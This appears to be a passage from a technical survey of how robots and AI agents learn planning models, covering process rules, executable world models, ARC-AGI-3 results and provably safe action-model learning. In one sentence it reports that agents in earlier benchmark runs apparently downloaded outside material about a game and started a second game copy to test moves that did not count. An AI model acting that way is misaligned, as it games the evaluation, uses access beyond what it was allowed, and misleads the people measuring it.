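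All these models assume that nothing changes unless the robot acts. But a kettle keeps heating after the robot switches on the burner and moves on to something else, and STRIPS actions have no delayed effects. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns a second kind of rule, for processes in the environment. Each rule has conditions that start the process, conditions that must stay true while it runs, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. For the kettle, the burner must be on and the kettle must stand on it, and after some time the water boils. The robot can also choose to wait, in which case the planner skips to the next time a fact changes.

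To learn the rules, ExoPredicator cuts its recordings wherever a fact changes and groups the pieces by what changed. A language model proposes possible conditions for each group C, and the learner keeps the rule L that maximises

p(C | L) · p(L),

where the first factor measures how well the rule explains the recorded changes and the second favours short rules. Predicates are short Python programs that can put questions to a vision-language model, and the learner selects them by a similar score.

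The robot started with its own skills and one or two demonstrations, then practised for up to three rounds. Liang and colleagues tested it on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated environments. These tasks had more objects and harder goals than those in training. The robot solved nearly all the tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes and blowing a ball through a maze with fans, and over 80% of those that involved boiling water and watering plants. ViLa with demonstrations did well on coffee, where the new plans resemble the old ones, but much worse elsewhere. A reinforcement learning method did not reach a high success rate even with 1,000 times as much practice. *VisualPredicator*, an earlier system that learns STRIPS-like rules, also struggled, although the team gave it all the necessary predicates. Its rules had to treat every outside event as an effect of waiting, and they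 did not include delays.

When Liang and colleagues gave hand-written rules the same delay for every process, the success rate fell almost to zero. In the boiling task, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or if the jug is already full. ExoPredicator learned only the first condition, so its model predicts that a robot can leave the tap running over a full jug without a spill. It probably missed the second condition because it learns one rule for each kind of change, and a rule cannot contain an "or".

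### Rejecting plans that would fail

The method in *From Reals to Logic and Back* (2024), by Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, needs no predefined predicates. It looks for relative positions of objects that recur often in raw recordings. But it still needs human demonstrations, according to Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026). Their simulated robot arm, working with two to four blocks, learned from 160,000 random movements instead.

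One method uses two networks, the first of which predicts how an action will move the blocks. This network passes its information through a layer of yes-or-no values, which become the symbols. Blocks in slightly different positions can have identical symbols, so the same action may have several outcomes in the symbolic model. Dogangun and colleagues record how often each outcome occurs, draw 100 ordinary planning models at random from these frequencies, and run a planner on each. For problems created with one random action, executed plans succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 62% when the model kept only the most frequent outcome. For problems created with five actions, the success rates were 29% and 22%.

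The second network has no yes-or-no layer and predicts positions more accurately, with an average error of 2.0 centimetres instead of 3.3. Before the robot moves, the system uses this network to simulate the candidate plans one by one, starting with the plan that came up most often. It rejects any plan whose predicted result is more than 7 centimetres from the goal. If no plan passes, the system searches for one directly in continuous positions, which takes much longer.

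Of the symbolic plans that passed this check, 94% succeeded in the simulator, and 91% of the rejected plans would have failed. The complete system succeeded about as often as continuous search alone. With four blocks, it averaged 4.8 seconds per problem, compared with 8.6 for continuous search alone, because symbolic planning solved about 60% of all problems within a few milliseconds.

The check compares two networks that learned from the same random movements, so both may be wrong where the data contain few examples of an important event. Errors also build up over long plans, and the success rate fell from 82% for problems with two actions to 60% for those with five. When the robot could observe the actual positions after its first action and plan again, the rates rose to 91% and 72%. Almost all the additional successes came from the continuous search. The symbolic planner usually failed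 because it lacked a rule for the step it needed, and observing the blocks again does not add one.

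## Can language models write the model as code, and does it help?

ExoPredicator, described in the last section, used short Python programs as predicates. A language model can write the rest of the planning model in Python too. The result is an *executable world model*, a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the predicted next state. It can count, repeat a step for every object, and use the "or" that ExoPredicator's rules lacked.

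### Write, replay, repair

Suppose the delivery robot works in a row of three cells and its two controls come without a manual. One has the label "right" and the other is just a button. An agent tries both, records what happens, and has a language model write a program that fits the record. The first draft might look like this:

```
def predict(s, action):
    if action == "right" and s.robot < 3:
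        s.robot += 1
        if s.holding:
            s.package = s.robot
    if action == "button" and s.robot == s.package:
        s.holding = True
    return s
```

Next, the agent does a replay check. It runs the recorded actions through the program and compares the predictions with what happened. Suppose the robot pressed the button twice in cell 2, and the first press lifted the package and the second put it down. The draft predicts the first press correctly, but it predicts that the package is still in the gripper after the second. Given this mismatch, the language model changes the faulty line to `s.holding = not s.holding`. The agent then replays the whole record, including the steps the program already predicted correctly, because a repair can break a rule that used to work.

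Once the program passes, the agent can use it to plan. From cell 1, with the package in cell 2, a search finds the plan "right, button, right, button". The agent carries out this plan on the real robot and compares each result with the prediction. If a result differs, the agent drops the rest of the plan, adds that result to the record and goes back to repairing the program.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares this loop to systems such as AlphaCode, where a language model proposes programs and a separate test filters them. The test is weaker here because the record covers only what the agent has tried, so a program that passes is consistent with that record but may not be correct.

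The version-space learners described earlier also looked for consistent models, but they chose from a fixed list of conditions and could keep track of every model that still fitted. Nobody can do that for all Python programs, so the loop produces just one of an unlimited number that fit, with no cautious or permissive boundary to fall back on. But the language model adds a lot of background knowledge, such as the fact that buttons often switch things on and off, so two presses may be enough to learn what a button does.

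Code also makes planning harder. A PDDL planner can use the preconditions to work backwards from the goal or to estimate how far away it is, but it can't do this with arbitrary Python. The search has to run the program repeatedly instead, so in many of these systems the language model also writes a planner for the task.

### From WorldCoder to OneLife

Tang, Key and Ellis presented WorldCoder in 2024. Its language model writes one program for the transitions and another for the rewards, and revises them when they contradict the recorded experience. Before the agent has earned any reward, a program that never predicts one fits the record perfectly but gives the planner nothing to aim for. WorldCoder therefore also requires the programs to predict a reward for at least one plan. Trying that plan either solves the task or provides evidence about the rules that matter for the goal. Sreedharan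 and Katz's optimistic learner, which assumed that every action achieves everything until it fails, uses the same idea.

WorldCoder starts from a symbolic description of the scene. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) argues that this requirement is WorldCoder's main restriction, because an accurate division into objects is rarely available in an unfamiliar environment.

A single large program is also awkward to repair, and a deterministic one can't represent chance. PoE-World, by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), replaces it with many small programs called experts. One might describe how a ball bounces and another how a ladder works. Each expert i gives a probability pᵢ to every possible next state s′, and the model multiplies them:

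p(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s, a)^wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a weight learned from the record. An expert with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no influence, and the language model can propose bad rules without ruining the overall model. The team tried the method on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

OneLife, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives each small program, or rule, a precondition. Only rules whose preconditions hold in the current state contribute to the prediction and have their parameters adjusted afterwards. This brings the code closer again to an action schema, with probabilities added. The setting is harsher than in the earlier work because the agent has a single life in a dangerous world with random events, and no person guides its exploration. Tests in a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, measured whether a model could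 tell plausible next states from implausible ones and whether the states it generated resembled the real ones. OneLife did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios, which is hardly a sign that learning chance events from one life is solved.

Language models can write PDDL instead of Python, and an ordinary planner can then use the result. In LLM+P, the best-known system of this kind, the language model only translates a description of the starting situation and the goal into PDDL, and a person supplies the action schemas. NL-PDDL, a 2026 system that states the actions in natural language, also needs someone to supply them, as Courtis and colleagues point out. If the language model writes the schemas without data, it can only describe how packages and grippers usually behave, not how this particular gripper does. In the UniPred experiments, schemas written this way in a single answer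 did far worse than schemas the system had tested and revised on demonstrations. Whether the code is PDDL or Python, most of the value seems to come from comparing it with data.

### Games with no stated rules

In the most demanding setting in this field, the agent gets only a screen and some unexplained buttons. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has been a standard test for this setting since March 2026. It is a collection of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do and what completes a level. Later levels may add new objects and rules.

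In the game ft09, for example, clicking certain squares changes them to the next colour in a fixed order. The level ends when each of these squares matches the colour indicated by a neighbouring key square. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so there are about 69 billion possible sequences of three clicks. Even with a perfect model, a planner has to be told, or discover, which clicks are worth considering.

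The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. An agent that needs no more actions than the baseline gets full credit for the level. One that needs twice as many gets a quarter of the credit, because the ratio is squared, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels have more weight. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6, so an agent that finishes only the first level scores at most 1/21, or 4.76%. The total is the average over all games. The score counts actions used for experiments, but not the computation between actions.

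ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games with 183 levels, which the foundation regards as an easier demonstration set, and other games that it keeps hidden. Developers can't tune an agent to the hidden games, and a language model can't have seen them in training, so public and hidden scores measure different things even though both are called ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The foundation later analyzed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring mistakes, which The Decoder describes in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The models noticed what an action did in one place but didn't turn it into a general rule. They mistook the game for a familiar one. They also sometimes finished an early level without understanding why, so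 they had nothing to apply to the next. A written model that has to reproduce the record might plausibly help with all three, though the analysis did not test that.

### OPINE-World: text, counts and code

The system of Courtis and colleagues extends WorldCoder to games where nobody supplies the objects. It keeps three descriptions of the game at once.

The first is ordinary text. It holds guesses too vague to write as code, such as "this colour may affect what that object does", along with possible goals, rejected explanations and open questions.

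The second is a table of counts. For each type of object, action and context, OPINE-World counts how often each effect occurred. If an effect e occurred C(e) times in n observations, and there are m possible effects, its estimated probability is

q(e) = (C(e) + 1) / (n + m).

The system then computes the entropy of these probabilities and divides it by log m, which gives a measure of uncertainty between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has pressed its button beside a package four times, and the package can either rise or stay put. If the package rose every time, the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6 and the uncertainty is 0.65. If it rose twice, both probabilities are 1/2 and the uncertainty is 1.

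Games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the model is missing a distinction. Here the missing fact could be whether the gripper was empty, as it was for the cautious learner whose log had no column for "free". OPINE-World passes the groups with the most unexplained variation to the language model, which looks for a property that separates the two outcomes, and keeps the property if it does. Afterwards each subgroup gets an exploration priority of

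1 − (count of the most common effect) / (1 + n).

An interaction that the agent has never tried has priority 1. The priority falls to 1/3 after two identical results and to 0.09 after ten. The agent therefore tends to try objects it has neglected rather than familiar ones.

The third layer is the Python program. One part turns the coloured grid into a list of objects with types and properties, another predicts transitions, another predicts rewards, and a planner searches for a way to the presumed goal. The replay check compares the predicted object properties and rewards with the record. A failed prediction stops the current plan, but the system may collect more failed predictions for up to five moves before it repairs the program, so that one repair can fix related errors. If the program is consistent with the record and there is a promising goal, the agent pursues that goal. Otherwise it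 runs an experiment based on the text and the counts.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.40% on the 25 public games, completing 20 games and 160 of the 183 levels. Without the table of counts, it scored 58.16% and completed 12 games and 126 levels. If the counts made no difference, a gap this consistent across the games would turn up about once in 2,300 experiments. Scores fell most in games where the agent never discovered something it needed. In cn04, the agent without the table spent hundreds of moves docking the same shapes in new arrangements and never worked out what a button did. Its score on wa30 fell from 100 to 5.

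Replacing the counts with random exploration made the system perform worse. When Courtis and colleagues cut off all runs at 400 actions per game, the full system scored 65.97%, the version without counts scored 52.96%, and a version that instead sent the agent to a random object with 10% probability scored 39.49%. In one game, though, the counts misled the agent into investigating an uncertainty that had nothing to do with the goal.

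The evidence for the text layer is thinner. On one game, the team gave several versions of the system the same record of 757 actions and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 other transitions. Programs from the full system predicted 83.9% of them exactly, compared with 66.9% for programs from a version that could not keep notes between sessions. The team ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs of the same version. The team also changed the game's rules to see how much code each version had to rewrite.

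Courtis and colleagues report an overall improvement from 1.5% to 78.40%, but the two figures probably come from different tests. No run in their results tables scored 1.5%. They also say that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.6 times as much as Opus 4.8, which would be about 7% if Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and the leading score on the hidden games in July was 7.78%. The 1.5% therefore looks like Opus 4.8's result on hidden games in the foundation's standard set-up, whereas the 78.40% is for public games with more elaborate software around the model. The 20-point loss without the counts is a much better measure of what the design adds, because that comparison uses the same games and language model. The design also takes a lot of computation, with a single game using up to 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

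### Taking the loop apart

Rodionov's first agent, from May 2026, also ran the whole loop on the public games. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fill in Python templates for the rules, the screen rendering and the planner. With GPT-5.5 it finished 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.12%. The agent combined an executable model with a replay check and regular requests to simplify the code, so we cannot tell from its score which of these mattered.

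Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in July. Four versions of a simpler agent played the same games, each with one more requirement than the last:

- The text-only version had to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version also had to maintain a simulator and a planner in Python, organised however it liked.
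- The simplification version received extra prompts between levels, asking it to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verification version also got fixed templates and checking programs, and had to reproduce the recorded screens exactly.

All four agents could run Python, so the text-only agent could write a small script for one-time use, but it was not required to keep a working simulator.

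The replay check in the fourth version rebuilds the start of every recorded attempt, advances the model with the recorded actions and compares all 4,096 cells of the screen after each action, apart from short animations. A second program checks that the planner can solve the completed levels inside the model. The agent may paste in by hand any visual detail it can't explain, but the replay check reports this as a warning. The prompt instructs the agent to run the checks after every change, but nothing forces it to.

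Each version played each game once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the more thorough "xhigh". Rodionov later ran two of the versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, after some updates to the surrounding software. The table shows the scores in percent, with token use in brackets, measured in millions of output tokens. An input token counts as a sixth of an output token, or a sixtieth if the system had already stored it.

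| Language model and effort | Text only | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |
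| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.34 (32) | – | – | 98.97 (91) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 95.97 (31) | – | – | 98.77 (103) |

Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator did little good by itself. It raised the score in one of four settings, by 4 points, and lowered it in both settings with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that building the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Prompting the agent to simplify its model raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest one, perhaps because an agent that does not yet understand a game can spoil a half-correct model by simplifying it.

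The verification agent came first in all six comparisons. If the four versions were equally good, the chance of it leading in all four settings of the main study would be 1 in 256, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of its advantage is far less certain, because every score comes from one attempt per game. In the game r11l, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh got stuck and scored 4.76, although it had scored 100 with a weaker setting. Had it scored 100 again, its average would have been 78.6 instead of 74.78, and its lead over the text-only agent would have been 6.1 points instead of 2.3. The advantage also can't be credited to the replay check alone, because the verification agent received templates and tools as well, and Rodionov did not test verification without simplification.

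In the main study, the verification agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text-only agent. Increasing the text-only agent's reasoning effort was a more efficient use of tokens than adding verification. With GPT-5.5, the text-only agent at xhigh reasoning effort scored 72.51 using 68 million tokens, while the verification agent at high scored 65.64 using 205 million. The text-only agent also scored higher in the same comparison with GPT-5.4, but by only 1.5 points.

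With GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification agent completed all 183 levels at both settings, while the text-only agent missed five at xhigh and none at max. People in the baseline needed 17,135 actions for the public games, the text-only agent 10,111 at max, and the verification agent 7,758. So an agent this capable could finish the games efficiently without a required simulator, prompts to simplify or a replay check. Adding them reduced its actions by another 23% but used more than three times as many tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an extra action could do, which is almost none in a puzzle game but may be more for a robot that could break something.

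Rodionov warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, which may have been in their training data. The agent's prompts and files didn't mention the benchmark or the games' real names, which makes recall harder, but a model might still recognise a game from the screen. In earlier versions of the test, one agent appears to have identified a game and downloaded outside material about it, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

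### The hidden games

Scores on the hidden games started much lower, but by September the best of them had caught up with the best public results. The foundation tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

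| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| July | Leading model | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are from the results the foundation released on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

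Memory alone makes a large difference. At its maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. No leading model on the official list had got past the first level of one game, cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the changes. In Rodionov's study, verification added between 2 and 13 points to the text-only agent's score. The games and models differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but forgetting its own reasoning evidently hurts an agent more than lacking a simulator. Rodionov's agents kept their conversation and files throughout a game, which may be why the text-only version did so well.

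The foundation also runs a competition on hidden games, for open-source programs that can run offline. Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56%. No one has won the $700,000 grand prize.

### Do strong agents need an explicit model?

Most of the successful designs let the agent decide whether to build a simulation of the game. Tufa Labs won the competition's first interim prize in June with an entry called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, it uses a small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python. The Duck keeps its recent history and drops the oldest messages. It can build a simulation, but its instructions deliberately give little guidance, and the team found that hand-made tools lowered its score. The second and third prizes went to agents that looked at pictures of the board and chose their next actions directly, with some written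 notes as memory. Faisal gives the score of the December entry but not its design. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the separate prize for papers, gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. The model can consult this evidence without having a finished theory of the game.

Companies that build agents have moved in the same direction. NVIDIA considered building its agent around an explicit model written as code, as in the system Tycho, but chose direct interaction because it wanted to test a general-purpose agent without a layer made for ARC. In a test using Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, Claude Opus 5 solved every level with ordinary file searches and short scripts. It read the board as text from a log and wrote code as needed.

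These agents still use models. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Rodionov's text-only agent had to write down how each game worked. The results are evidence against forcing a capable agent to maintain one particular kind of program, but no one has tested how much an agent would lose if it could not form explicit rules at all.

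However, outsiders can check a program much more easily than notes. Anyone can replay the record through Rodionov's simulators and see where the simulators are wrong. A model's private shorthand is harder to test. For example, the provider adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% preserves reasoning that ARC Prize itself calls opaque.

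## What guarantees can a learned model carry?

A program that passes the replay check is consistent with everything the agent has tried so far, but the next plan made with it may still fail. Juba and colleagues give an extreme example, a model in which every effect is correct and no action has any preconditions. Like the pick schema that had no preconditions, this model is consistent with any log of successful actions. In the delivery domain, a planner using it would solve every one-package problem with a single action. The plan for getting package p to c3 would be just drop(p,c3), wherever the robot is and whether or not it is holding the package.

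The field's vocabulary can hide this gap. The FAMA paper proves that its system is "sound" and "complete", but Juba and colleagues point out that these words, as used there, describe how reliably the system finds a consistent model, not whether plans from that model work.

### Keeping every condition that might matter

*SAM (safe action model) learning* guarantees that plans work. Stern and Juba introduced it for propositional models in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017). They had in mind situations where a plan has to succeed the first time. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body and cannot stop to plan again. Juba and colleagues extended the method to lifted models in 2021.

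The learner receives traces of successful actions with complete states. For each action schema, it starts with no effects and with every precondition that the predicates and parameters can express, including negative ones such as "the robot is not holding o". Then it goes through the recorded steps and applies two rules:

- If a condition was false before the action, remove it from the preconditions.
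- If a fact changed during the action, add this change to the effects.

The result is the cautious boundary of the version space described earlier, with negative conditions included.

The proof that every plan from this model works assumes that the log records every fact correctly, that each action has fixed effects, that its real preconditions are simple conditions that must all hold, and that no action names the same object twice.

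1. The action is possible in reality. Every real precondition held each time the action succeeded, so the learner never removed it. The learned schema contains all the real preconditions, perhaps with some superfluous ones.
2. Every change that the model predicts will happen. The learner lists an effect only after the action has caused it, and an action with fixed effects will cause it again.
3. Nothing else will change. Suppose the action has a real effect that the learner has missed, such as switching on the light. Then the light must have been on before every recorded success, or the log would show the change. But in that case "the light is on" is still among the learned preconditions, so the light is on in this state too, and the missed effect makes no difference.
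4. The model and reality therefore agree on the next state. The same argument applies to the next action, and so on until the goal.

The proof holds for any number of traces. The learner is also no more cautious than it has to be. If a condition held in every recorded success, the data can't rule out that it is a real precondition, so a learner that dropped it would risk being unsound. Juba and colleagues prove that no learner that guarantees soundness can allow more from the same traces.

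The drawback is that a planner using the model may find no plan for a solvable problem. Stern and Juba note that no finite number of traces can rule this out, because a rare action might never appear in them, or only in a few kinds of state. They instead ask how many traces are enough to make such failures rare.

### How many traces are enough?

Suppose that problems come from some fixed source, which the learner does not know, and that a planner with the true model solves each of them. The learner receives the resulting traces. Juba and colleagues prove that the following number is sufficient:

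m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · Σ_{F,A} ∏_t arity(A,t)^arity(F,t) + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of traces, the learned model will then fail to solve a new problem from the same source with probability at most ε. The sum runs over all pairs of a predicate F and an action schema A, and arity(A,t) is the number of parameters of type t that A has. The product counts the ways of filling the predicate's arguments with the action's parameters. For the delivery domain, the counts are:

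| Action | at | atP | hold | free | adjacent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move(c,c') | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| pick(o,c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| drop(o,c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total is 17. With ε and δ both at 5%, the robot needs 807 traces. Reducing δ to 1% adds only 33 traces, but reducing ε to 1% instead raises the number needed to 4,035.

The formula comes from counting models. A schema can require each of the 17 facts to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and its effect on each fact also has three options. That makes 3³⁴, or about 17 quadrillion, possible models. A model is bad if it blocks the solutions to more than a fraction ε of the problems. A bad model is compatible with one random trace with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m traces with probability at most e^(−εm). The bound on m is large enough that these probabilities add up to at most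 δ over all 17 quadrillion models.

The size of the grid and the number of packages do not appear in the formula. They do affect Stern and Juba's bound for propositional models:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

Here |A| is the number of separate actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. A ten-by-ten grid with five packages has 1,360 separate actions and seven state variables: the robot's cell, whether the gripper is free, and the location of each package. A package can be in any of the 100 cells or in the gripper, so d is 101. The bound is about 5.7 million traces, so lifting reduces the requirement by a factor of about 7,000.

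In practice, learning can be much faster than either bound. Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve benchmark domains, and it recovered the real model from one trace in eleven of them and from two in the twelfth. FAMA also recovered every model, but never from fewer steps than SAM. In one floor-painting problem it needed 52 steps, compared with SAM's 16. However, the team knew the real models and stopped each run when the learned model matched. Someone without the real model cannot do that, but can still calculate the bound if they know the predicates and action parameters.

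Even a model that meets the bound gives an ambiguous answer when it offers no plan. Suppose that a share μ = 90% of delivery problems have a solution and that the model misses 5% of those. Following Stern and Juba, the probability that a problem is solvable although the planner found nothing is

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) = 0.045 / 0.145 ≈ 31%.

To bring this down to 5%, ε would have to be about 0.6%, which takes about 6,900 traces. Stern and Juba add that if the planner that produced the traces failed to solve hard problems, the bound covers only the kind of problem it could solve.

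### What richer rules cost

The soundness proof fails if a real precondition contains an "or". Suppose the robot can pick up a package if its gripper is free or if it has a magnet. The log contains one pick with a free gripper and no magnet, and one with a magnet and a full gripper. Neither condition held in both picks, so SAM drops both, and its model allows a robot with a full gripper and no magnet to pick up a package. Juba and colleagues suggest treating every "or" of up to k conditions as an additional candidate precondition. This restores soundness but raises the first term of the bound to the kth power. For k = 2, the delivery robot would need about 28,000 traces instead of 807.

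Actions that name the same object twice cause a different problem. If the log contains only spray(c2,c2), after which cell c2 is wet, the learner cannot determine whether spray(c,c') wets the first cell, the second or both. An extension of SAM stays sound by splitting the action into several versions, each applicable only where the outcome is certain, but the number of versions can grow exponentially.

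*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, an algorithm that handles quantities such as battery charge. N-SAM treats the relevant numbers in each successful step as the coordinates of a point. It allows the action anywhere in the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the robot has moved with charges of 40%, 70% and 90%, the learned model allows it to move with any charge from 40% to 90%, but not with a full battery. If the real preconditions are linear inequalities, the region they describe has no dents or holes either, so the hull must lie inside it and the model is sound. N-SAM learns the numeric effects by linear regression.

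N-SAM allows an action that involves n numbers only after at least n + 1 suitably varied observations. An improved version can use fewer. In the Farmland domain, moving workers between farms involves three numbers, so N-SAM still excludes the action after three observations. The improved version allows it at the three observed points and everywhere between them. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no sound learner can allow more from the same traces.

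Numeric models can lose the guarantee that failures become rare. Mordoch and colleagues show that no sound learner can give this guarantee if a precondition may compare two quantities, as in x ≤ y. For example, suppose all the successful states lie on a circle inside the permitted region. A new point on the circle is always outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, however many there are. Conditions on a single quantity, such as a charge of at least 10%, do not cause this problem. The soundness proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which is why numerical imprecision could spoil plans in the online Farmland experiments described earlier.

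**Conditional effects.** Suppose the robot wipes a plate, and every wet sponge in the log was also dirty. The learner cannot tell whether the plate gets wet because the sponge is wet or because it is dirty. Conditional-SAM, the algorithm from *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, keeps the model sound by adding a precondition that the plate is already wet, the sponge is neither wet nor dirty, or the sponge is both.

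Someone also has to tell Conditional-SAM the largest number n of facts that a condition can contain. For a propositional model with |F| facts, its bound is

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ)).

With 20 facts, 10 actions, and ε and δ both at 5%, this gives about 610,000 traces for n = 1, 16 million for n = 2 and 264 million for n = 3. A lower bound in the same paper shows that no sound learner can avoid this exponential growth.

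The models can also be accurate but hard to plan with. In the paper's experiments on CityCar, the learned model allowed 99% of the actions that were really possible, but planners solved only 25% of the test problems and ran out of time on the rest. Additional traces lowered the success rate, because once the learner had seen a road being demolished, it added a complicated rule for demolition. Complex preconditions also caused the Nurikabe time-outs that Jewett and colleagues reported in August 2026. The same team compared two versions of a CityCar model learned by OHCAM, one with minimal preconditions and one with cautious ones. On some tasks, the planner succeeded with the minimal version and timed out with the cautious one, so caution can increase planning time as well as the amount of data needed.

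### Hidden facts and wrong facts

A learned model can still be sound when the log hides some facts, provided that, for each fact, the learner ignores every step in which the log does not show that fact both before and after the action. The proof still works because it considers each fact separately. But the model may remain too restrictive forever. If the log never shows whether a cell is lit before a pick, the learner keeps both "lit" and "not lit" as preconditions, which no state can satisfy. Juba and colleagues therefore expect useful guarantees only when the missing information is benign enough. Later work has produced a version of SAM for partial observability.

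Wrong facts are more dangerous, since a single missed package permanently removes the precondition atP(o,c). If the sensor misses 5% of the time, this has a 92% chance of happening within 50 successful picks, so more data makes the model less trustworthy. Juba and colleagues believe the method could tolerate independent random errors if their rate is known or is the same for every fact, but soundness would then hold only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ, and actions also have chance outcomes, a sound learner seems impossible, because a real precondition that the sensor sometimes misses would look just like a fact that merely tends to be true when the action is taken.

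Noise can also make a cautious model useless. In Jewett and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, planners using the model learned by Conditional-SAM found no plan for any magnetic-block task.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Suppose one package in fifty slips from the gripper during a pick. SAM does not detect the inconsistency, because hold(o) stays on the list of effects once a pick has succeeded. The model predicts that every pick will succeed, but a plan with ten picks will work only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

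An *interval model* gives each outcome a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If the robot has attempted n picks, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that the observed success rate differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 98 successes in 100 attempts and a δ of 5%, the margin is 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.844 to 1. The planner then prepares for the worst values in the intervals:

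V(s) = max_a min_P Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · V(s')

V(s) is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from state s, with V(s) = 1 in goal states. The planner chooses the action a, and the minimum ranges over all probabilities P that the intervals allow. For a delivery that needs five successful picks in a row, the guarantee is 0.844⁵, or 43%, although the best estimate for the whole delivery is 90%. With the same success rate over 10,000 attempts, the guarantee rises to 84%. Juba and Stern's stochastic version of SAM (2022) learns an interval model of this kind.

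Intervals account for limited data but not for missing predicates. If the gripper slips only on wet packages and the model has no predicate for "wet", the interval estimates the average slip rate across the wet and dry packages in the data. On a shipment of wet packages, the gripper could slip far more often than the interval's upper bound.

Counting outcomes also requires a manageable set of states, which a camera does not provide. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to compress observations into a small number of discrete states in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*. Existing neural world models can also use discrete codes, but the well-known DreamerV2 has 32³² possible codes, too many to list. One can extract a complete table of transition probabilities from a network with fewer states. A model checker, a program that computes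 exact probabilities from such tables, can then find a policy.

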